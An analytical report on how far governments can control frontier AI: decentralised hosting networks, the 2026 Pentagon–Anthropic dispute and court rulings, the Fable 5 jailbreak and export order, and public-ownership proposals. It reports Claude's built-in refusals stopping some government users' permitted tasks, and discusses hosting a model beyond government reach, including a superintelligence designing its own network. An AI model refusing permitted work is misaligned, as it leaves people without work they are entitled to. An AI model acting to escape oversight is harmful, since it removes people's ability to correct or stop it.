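A handful of companies design nearly all advanced accelerators, so governments can restrict new sales. Recovering chips already in use would be harder. Epoch AI estimated that these were equivalent to 15.7 million Nvidia H100s in late 2025. The largest data centres each had the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2 per cent of the total. In theory, that leaves plenty of chips for a decentralised network, but large companies own many of them and have their own uses for them.

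A host that rents its server from a cloud company can lose it as soon as the company is ordered to cut it off. A network might have hundreds of participants in dozens of countries and still depend on three or four cloud companies. Covenant-72B had a similar weakness because it relied on Cloudflare for storage, though given time the participants could have moved to another storage company.

A site with 300,000 accelerators uses hundreds of megawatts of electricity, which nobody can hide. A server with eight B200s draws at most about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home car chargers, so an electricity company would have little reason to notice one. But replacing the large site would take 37,500 of these servers, and somebody would have to recruit thousands of hosts without attracting attention.

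Internet providers can block a network's known addresses or slow its traffic. If they added 100 milliseconds to each link in the 20-host example, the time per token would rise from one second to three. Training would slow less if the sites rarely exchanged data, because they would work alone most of the time. Encryption and rerouting would help the hosts avoid blocks but add further delay.

Officials can also join a network that admits strangers. New hosts need other hosts' addresses to connect, so an investigator with a server could collect those addresses. Governments could then prosecute hosts at home and ask other governments for help with the rest. This works badly against hosts in a country that wants to protect the network, as a rival state might.

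*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates community networks from large companies that spread one training run over several of their own data centres. The companies do this mainly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Such a run uses some of the same methods as a community network, but governments keep nearly as much leverage as before because they can still give an order to the one company that owns every site.

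### What would need new inventions

Someone could keep a published model running today against one government's wishes by downloading the weights and setting up a few servers in a country that didn't object. They could also adapt the model there. They wouldn't need a network of home computers, and the model would run at normal speed because each copy would be in one place.

Hosting a secret frontier model among strangers is much harder. Long and colleagues' protection against copying would have to work on models a thousand times larger than those it was tested on. Hosts would need a way to prove, without much extra computation, that they had done their calculations correctly. They would also need a way to admit newcomers without a gatekeeper, and without letting one attacker pose as thousands of participants. The model would probably need a new design that sends fewer messages back and forth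 for each token, so that it could run at a useful speed over long distances.

The main obstacle to training a frontier model from scratch over the internet is finding hundreds of times more computing power than any decentralised training network has used, and giving its owners a reason to lend it.

A developer facing government seizure within a few weeks would have no time for any of this. It could only publish the weights or copy them to servers abroad, unless the superintelligence itself designed the network, as the LessWrong proposal assumes.

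## The US government's orders to Anthropic, February to September 2026

In 2026 Anthropic found out what the US government can already make a developer do without seizing it. In February the Pentagon threatened to force the company to supply its model on the military's terms, then shut it out of defence work. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two newest and most powerful models, and the company withdrew both models from everyone for nearly three weeks.

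### Two limits on military use

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Most of what followed is undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own versions, called Claude Gov, and that July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms let military users do things that ordinary customers could not, such as offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had kept both limits throughout, and the Pentagon had still given it a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

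Anthropic delivered Claude Gov as a finished model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon tested before anyone used it. The model then ran on systems that Anthropic could not reach, so the company could not see users' prompts, change the model or switch it off. Apart from any refusals that Anthropic had trained into the model, only a contract prevented the military from putting it to the two banned uses. The Pentagon and its contractors therefore controlled the running copy, though Anthropic could still train the next model.

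In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the same two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, given how grave a mistake could be. He repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

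Hegseth, the defence secretary, made "any lawful use" policy on 9 January 2026 by ordering officials to put the phrase in every contract for AI services. He argued that the law and elected leaders should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. This offer of flexibility made the worry about a veto worse, and a commander would have good reason to dislike it.

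An incident that month added to the mistrust. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

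Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as too risky to use or as too important to do without.

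### What the Defense Production Act allows

The act's main powers of compulsion fall into three kinds, as explained by Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*:

- Priority orders put the government at the front of the queue for something a company already sells. Agencies use these regularly, including for software.
- Compelled contracts make a company accept government work and carry it out.
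- Allocation lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. During the Korean War the government used it to ration aluminium and copper.

Officials have much less experience with compelled contracts and allocation than with priority orders. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeal court, has documented that presidents have rarely used allocation since the Korean War. President Joe Biden had applied the act to AI, but he used only its power to collect information, requiring developers to report on their training runs and safety tests. That precedent makes it harder to argue that the act does not cover AI at all, but requiring reports is very different from requiring a developer to supply a model.

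According to Rozenshtein, Hegseth might have wanted Anthropic either to supply the same model without the contractual limits or to train the safeguards out of it. Rozenshtein separated the two demands because the law treats them differently.

If the government ordered Claude without Anthropic's limits, it would argue that it was ordering an existing product, since the weights would be identical and only the terms of sale would change. The president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he chooses seems to cover that change. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service and that it does not sell Claude to anyone without them. The act's regulations partly support Anthropic, because a company may normally reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or if the order is for an item it does not supply. But the Commerce Department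 can override either exception.

Rozenshtein thought that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government, although he later filed a brief on Anthropic's side in a related case. It also came out in court that dropping the two limits would have required no change to the software, which helps the government's case.

**A retrained model** looks much more like a new product. Baker argues that if Congress had meant to make companies produce things they do not ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly. Federal agencies have read the Defense Production Act more broadly, and the government could point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology. Courts might still hesitate. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had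 not granted the power. The government would have a better case under the act, which does grant powers of compulsion, than under the general statute it used against Apple.

Anthropic could also argue that choosing how a model behaves is a form of expression, so an order to retrain Claude would force the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in 2024 that some choices made through algorithms are protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. This argument doesn't depend on whether publishing a model's weights is speech, so a developer that lost on that question might still persuade a court that the government cannot dictate what its model refuses to do.

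A company that disobeys an order faces criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order within days. The threat of an order can also be enough to make a company comply. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

Hegseth never issued an order, so no court decided whether the act covers either demand. The extension that kept the act in force during the dispute ran only to September 2026, so a president could repeat the threat after that only if Congress renewed the act again.

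### The ban

Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms. President Donald Trump responded online the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out.

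About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that, if enforced, this would stop Amazon and Google, both Pentagon contractors, from providing the computers on which Anthropic runs its models. When the government wanted comparable restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei, Congress passed a law.

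Endrias and Rozenshtein described the government's approach as close to a "partial nationalization" of the industry. That overstates it, since Trump had just said that the government did not want the technology. But the ban would have affected Anthropic's access to cloud computing, which the company does not control itself. A developer can keep its weights, staff and release authority and still be unable to serve its model if every large cloud company has to drop it.

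OpenAI announced its own classified contract with the Pentagon the day after the ban. It claimed three limits, on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Critics doubted that these would restrict the Pentagon much, because the published wording tied them to laws and Pentagon policies that the government can change. If the critics are right, the two companies differed mainly in who could alter their limits.

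Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Endrias and Rozenshtein cite, US forces had used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's announcement.

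### The California ruling

Hegseth's designation relied on a law known as section 3252, which concerns sensitive defence computer systems, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Before this dispute, officials had publicly used these laws only once, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeal court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 act, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on 9 March.

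Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. Her order rejected the section 3252 designation. That section covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this means covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

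The government's account of the danger had also changed. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic then produced evidence that it could do neither, and a week later Michael wrote only about the risk from future updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a new version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and that many other software suppliers could also try to hide something harmful in an update.

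She found serious faults in the procedure. The law requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure would do, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted that there were none, but nothing in the record showed that he had considered any. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

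On free speech, Lin concluded that the government would not have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. The two limits had been in place for two years without complaint, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought the government's later conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Officials had discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it.

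The government replied, reasonably, that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty, and that the trouble began only when it rejected a contract term. The rejection explains why the Pentagon might change suppliers, but not why Hegseth told other companies to stop all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. The government conceded that he had no legal authority to give that instruction.

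According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the government had also conceded that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside defence. It had conceded, too, that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system.

Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and said the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Anthropic lost one notable claim, which was that Trump's directive, like Truman's steel seizure, had no legal basis. Lin ruled that the company had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his powers.

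### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April they refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures together would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

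On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The ruling lists Anthropic's supporters, who included retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. One outside brief supported the government.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, based the decision on the wording of the 2018 act, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product in order to "deny" its function. Katsas gave both verbs their neutral dictionary meanings, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case. "Manipulate" means to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" means to decline to allow it. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks,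 so on this reading it manipulates the product to deny a function. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the act concerns what a supplier does, not its motives.

The court also relied on its observation that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin had given less weight to one such case, in which the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

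Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no remote "kill switch". Judge Katsas replied that Anthropic still shapes each new version of its model, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". A government that had seized a model would face the same problem, since it would still need new versions.

The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments more briefly. Hegseth had claimed urgency and skipped the advance notice that the 2018 act normally requires. Katsas held that any mistake in doing so was harmless because Anthropic had later seen the Pentagon's reasons, answered them and failed to change Hegseth's mind. On free speech, he found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because Anthropic wanted more regulation of AI.

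Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The act lists manipulation alongside sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. She thought this showed that Congress meant subversive, deceptive acts, whereas Anthropic had enforced its limits honestly and openly. She also said that any company replacing Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk the same label.

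Henderson's warning is hard to answer because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, any of them might qualify as a risk if its model refused a task the Pentagon wanted done. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had worried that AI models are unpredictable, and Rao called them a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But that is true of every frontier model, as the government conceded in California. The majority's approach lets the defence secretary decide which of these companies to exclude, and judges would rarely overrule him.

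### Why both rulings can stand

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply chain act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
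| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from defence supply upheld |

The rulings apply to separate legal actions, though Hegseth took both on the same day and for much the same reasons. Bot Mutiny notes that Katsas wrote he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The judges disagreed about why the government acted, but it is possible to obey both rulings because Lin's order does not force the Pentagon to use Claude.

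Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Trump's order to the other federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business remain unlawful under the California ruling.

The two rulings may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

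### The order to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic, the letter required it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreigners anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Rozenshtein called the effect a "global kill switch".

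The two sides agreed that someone had jailbroken Fable, meaning they had got round its safeguards, but disagreed about how much it mattered. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated the jailbreak. He said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused, and the order was a last resort.

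Anthropic described a narrow jailbreak that revealed a handful of minor software vulnerabilities. It said that the government had known about them before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

The warning reportedly came from Amazon, which helps the government's case, because Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic as well as a supplier and had little to gain from a false alarm. Yet if GPT-5.5 could do the same, withdrawing Fable protected nobody from those flaws. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Hegseth also celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, which made it easier to suspect a grudge. Without the details of the jailbreak, outsiders cannot tell which side was right about the danger.

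### Weights, outputs or any access

The government did not publish its legal basis for the order. Rozenshtein thought it was most likely relying on export law and an "is informed" letter. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. This would explain why the order covered Anthropic's own staff.

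How much the government could lawfully restrict depends on what it was trying to control:

| Target | Legal argument | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Strong, because weights are themselves technology | Foreign staff without permanent residence, but not ordinary users |
| Dangerous outputs | Arguable, because some answers contain information needed to make or use controlled items | Foreigners seeking those answers |
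| Any use of the model | Doubtful, because export law has not usually covered software used over the internet | Every foreign user |

A control on weights would not stop customers from jailbreaking a model, because they never receive the weights. It might make the problem worse by locking out researchers who could repair the safeguards. In the longer term, it would make it hard for American developers to employ foreign scientists, on whom they rely heavily.

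Controlling outputs fits the stated danger better. Suppose a foreign user asks Fable for working code to break into a particular system. If tools for such attacks are under export control, an answer with the information needed to build one might count as controlled technology, while help with a wedding speech would not. The government would need a reason to block harmless requests as well, and the obvious one is that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate them from dangerous ones. The argument over the jailbreak therefore mattered legally as well as for safety.

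A ban on all foreign use is the hardest to defend. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act because existing law did not clearly cover remote use. Government lawyers would therefore have to explain why the department already had a power that the House thought required a new law.

Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. A ruling from the D.C. Circuit took more than six months. A government that can impose a restriction in an evening and lift it within weeks may never have to defend it before an appeals court.

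### Voluntary review

Another June measure, an executive order, looked milder. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October, argues that the government has ended up with one anyway.

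The argument rests on what happens to a developer that goes ahead without approval. Under a formal licensing law it would be acting illegally, whereas here nothing requires approval, but the developer would know that officials had already made Anthropic withdraw two models on a Friday evening. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer may therefore find it safer to wait for informal approval.

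This differs from a licence in that a company can still decline the review without committing an offence, and the government would need another power, such as export control, to stop the release. In other respects the informal system is harsher than a licensing law would be, because it has no published standard for approval and no clear route of appeal, much like the encryption licensing that Bernstein challenged. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

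Days before the June letter, Amodei had called for a stronger government power. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Several bills in Congress would create such a formal power.

Early access also lets officials learn what a model can do before the public does. Bostrom expected this kind of openness to make nationalisation easier. An American developer could apparently avoid this scrutiny by publishing its model's weights, because the review reportedly exempts open models.

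### How much control the government gained

| Power | How far the government went | What it gained | What Anthropic kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence procurement | Excluded Claude | Freedom to use only suppliers that accept its terms | The model and its other customers |
| Export control | Had two models withdrawn for 19 days | A temporary off switch | Weights and the ability to retrain |
| Voluntary review | Asked for up to 30 days' access | Early knowledge and a chance to delay a release | The formal decision to release |
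| Defense Production Act | Threatened to use it | Pressure in negotiations | Everything |

The Pentagon asked in February for Claude without the two limits and did not get it. It could refuse to buy the model but could not make Anthropic change the terms. The threat of exclusion is powerful against a company that depends on government work but much weaker against one with a large private business, unless officials can also scare away its customers and cloud suppliers. Hegseth's wider ban might have done that.

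Export control let officials stop everyone outside Anthropic from using Fable 5 for a time, but it did not let them run the model themselves or change how it behaved. Anthropic's American staff could presumably have kept working with it. A similar order against a developer with a superintelligence would stop sales but leave the developer in control of the system.

The Defense Production Act comes closest to letting the government take a model, and it would probably work best on models that a developer already supplies, as with an order for another copy of Claude Gov. The regulations let a developer refuse an order for an item it does not supply, such as a system it keeps for its own research, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. An order to remake such a system would also raise the doubts about forced retraining. A president who wanted the weights of an unreleased superintelligence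 could try the act, ask Congress for a new law, or claim emergency powers of the kind that the Supreme Court refused Truman.

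## Proposals for public ownership, and whether a seized company would keep working

The US government's orders of 2026 left Anthropic's owners in place. During the same months, Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and several writers proposed that the public own part or all of the leading AI developers. They disagreed about how much to take and whether to pay for it. Some mainly wanted to share the money, while others wanted control of the technology.

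### Who would own what

Sanders argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that developers built their models from the writing, code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should own a share of the result. He pointed to Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money for decades.

The bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate the two. A seven-member commission would hold the shares and use the votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to his Senate office in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied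 by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

Because the bill calls the transfer a tax, the government would pay shareholders nothing. Shareholders would probably sue. They could argue that taking half a company requires compensation whatever Congress calls it, or that the transfer is a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

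Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year from a 5 per cent dividend. OpenAI and Anthropic were worth about $1.8 trillion together in June, so half of both would have been worth less than $1 trillion. Most of the fund would have to come from other companies, presumably including the AI arms of the technology giants. The dividend would total $350 billion a year. AI developers could not pay out that much: OpenAI expects to burn through $45 billion this year, according to a report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). If the fund instead sold 5 per cent of its shares each year to make the payments, its stake would fall from 50 to about 30 per cent in ten years, and its voting power would fall too.

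The plan's two aims can also conflict. A commission that blocked a dangerous training run would probably lower the share price, and therefore everybody's payment. Schena (2026) warns in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that a public fund of AI stock would require many hard choices, and the choice between these two aims may be the hardest. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) praises both aims but rejects the 50 per cent stake as the way to reach them. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) wants the government to take more than half, and argues that executives who predict mass unemployment from their own products can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair.

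Trump's idea is much vaguer. In June he said he would meet "12 or 15 executives" to discuss "giving back something to the public", according to press reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). In July OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5 per cent of the company, worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation, or a one-off sum of about $125 per American. The stake would give officials a financial interest in OpenAI's success without giving the government any control.

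A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as an early sign of contingency planning, but the phrase alone would not bring any company into public ownership.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose waiting until the companies fail before nationalising them. The research side of each company would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. Local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. Staff would earn civil-service pay, and anyone unhappy with that could leave.

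The event that would trigger this plan looked more plausible in August than it does now. On 4 December, Anthropic's shares were about 45 per cent above their offer price. OpenAI is in more trouble. Forlini reports that its sales are running at roughly $50 billion a year, about the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below what the company expected. But it reportedly has $130 billion, enough to cover almost three more years of losses at this year's rate.

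The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to confiscate AI companies without compensating their owners. Ackerman (2026) wrote *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* after readers mistook an earlier column for a call to bail the companies out, and he replied that the owners of a "weapon of mass destruction" should get nothing. He calls this a question of sovereignty and thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act. The act no longer allows seizures, so his plan would need new legislation. Withholding compensation would also require either a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court willing to drop the rule that requires it.

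| Proposal | What the state would get | What the owners would get |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half the shares, with votes | Nothing for that half |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5 per cent of OpenAI | Less political pressure, they hope |
| Blackburn's draft | Nothing yet | Not specified |
| Schneier and Sanders | All of OpenAI and Anthropic, if they fail | No "golden parachute" |
| Ackerman | The AI companies | Nothing |

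### Objections to state ownership

Adam Thierer makes the free-market case against all of these plans in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He treats small government shareholdings as a soft form of nationalisation, because both rest on the premise that AI is too important to leave to competition. He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, because companies can try them and fail. In his view, once the government owns part of the industry, officials have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support, and they are likely to protect the companies the government already owns. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations.

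Thierer's alternative is a good answer to people who mainly want to share the money, since a government can tax a company's profits without owning it. It answers Ackerman and Blackburn less well, because a tax does not determine who may give orders to a superintelligence, and general regulations do so only if officials can enforce them against whoever has one.

Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt, describes Trump's version as a president demanding a cut from companies in return for not attacking them. He asks how the public would receive any money and who would bear the loss if AI shares collapsed. He also accuses investors who denounced Joe Biden's mild AI rules of keeping quiet about Trump's plans. Their silence may be hypocritical, but it isn't evidence about whether public ownership would work.

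Public ownership would also make the government a part-owner of the companies it regulates. If it owned half of OpenAI, it would lose money whenever it delayed one of the company's models and would gain when it delayed a rival's. The danger to civil liberties is more serious. In his original article, Sanders promised the government equal representation on each company's board. If that arrangement had been in place in February, when the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limit on surveillance, government appointees would have held half the seats on Anthropic's board.

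Sanders's commission is meant to be independent of the president, and the bipartisan list of candidates from Congress would help. But the president would still choose from the list and could pick those who seemed most compliant. Leaving the companies alone does not solve the problem either, because it leaves the same powers with a few unelected founders.

### What Anthropic would cost

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November gave the company a public price, which is roughly what the government would have to pay in compensation for seizing it.

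Anthropic's market value is its number of shares multiplied by the price of one. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company at about $1.75 trillion when the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, which implies about 18 billion shares. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) reported nearly $2.2 trillion at $122.14 a share on 3 December, which implies almost the same number. But a Chinese market report from the same day, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), gave only $1.57 trillion at $118.86, which implies about 13.2 billion. The two counts probably include different kinds of share. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public.

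On 4 December the shares stood 45 per cent above the $83 offer price, or at about $120.

| Share price | Whole company, 18 billion shares | Half | Whole company, 13.2 billion shares | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83, offer price | $1.49 trillion | $0.75 trillion | $1.10 trillion | $0.55 trillion |
| $97.17, first close | $1.75 trillion | $0.87 trillion | $1.28 trillion | $0.64 trillion |
| About $120, 4 December | $2.17 trillion | $1.08 trillion | $1.59 trillion | $0.79 trillion |

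Half of Anthropic would therefore cost about $1.1 trillion using the larger share count. That count is safer to use because a government taking the company would have to pay every kind of shareholder. The cost is about 11 times the Manhattan Project's peak yearly cost, scaled to today's economy. Waiting from the close of the first day of trading until 4 December would have added about $210 billion.

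The government could not buy half the company on the stock exchange. Anthropic (2026) reported that the public offering was 1.127 billion shares, about 6 per cent of 18 billion shares. Officials would have to negotiate with the founders, staff and early investors who hold most of the rest, or compel them by law.

A buyer would recover some of the purchase price from Anthropic's cash. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing. It then raised about $118 billion by selling shares to the public and to a group of its suppliers and partners, so a buyer in late November would have acquired roughly $250 billion in cash. The buyer would also have taken on Anthropic's spending commitments. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, a figure taken from Anthropic's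 share prospectus, and Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at about $800 billion. A government could try to cancel some of these contracts, but it would then have fewer computers to run what it had bought.

Owning half the stock would not necessarily give a government control. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters through one special share, and a separate trust elects most of the directors (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If every other share carried an equal vote, a government with half of them would have about 25 per cent of the votes. It would have spent over a trillion dollars, and the founders could still outvote it. To take control, it would also need the special share or a law that overrode the company's voting rules.

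Confiscation would avoid the bill but create other problems. The suppliers that bought Anthropic shares in November include Nvidia, Google, Broadcom and an arm of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. A state laboratory would need all of them to keep supplying it after the government had taken their shares without compensation.

### Why a coerced laboratory might fall behind

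In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on a few years' work on the technical side of a frontier laboratory to argue that one cannot be relied on to keep working under a new owner, as a steel mill can. There is no reliable recipe for a leading model. Researchers choose settings for huge training runs partly by judgement, and experiments often succeed or fail for reasons nobody understands at first. Much of what matters is tacit knowledge, skill that people have never written down. The government cannot seize that knowledge, and Californian law lets researchers move freely between competitors.

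A good team is hard to replace, even with a lot of money. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind on packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but in early 2026 it was still behind both. Many of the most important researchers are already rich, so they can afford to leave on principle.

jhallard imagines the February dispute continuing. The government first forces Anthropic to supply an existing model on its own terms, but within a few months that model is out of date. It then gets the newest one and finds that Claude itself refuses some military tasks, because the refusals are in the weights. Finally it compels the company to train them out. The company does so, and the trouble starts:

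1. **Work slows.** People stop staying late, write more memos to protect themselves and take fewer risks. The retrained model takes twice as long as usual.
2. **Senior staff leave.** Three or four go in a month, probably alignment researchers first. Their replacements have to learn fragile systems that nobody fully documented.
3. **Funding weakens.** Investors realise that the government could take what they are paying for. The company's value falls while its computing bills stay the same.
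4. **The government bails the company out.** In return it demands board seats, reports and more classified work, all of which slow research further.
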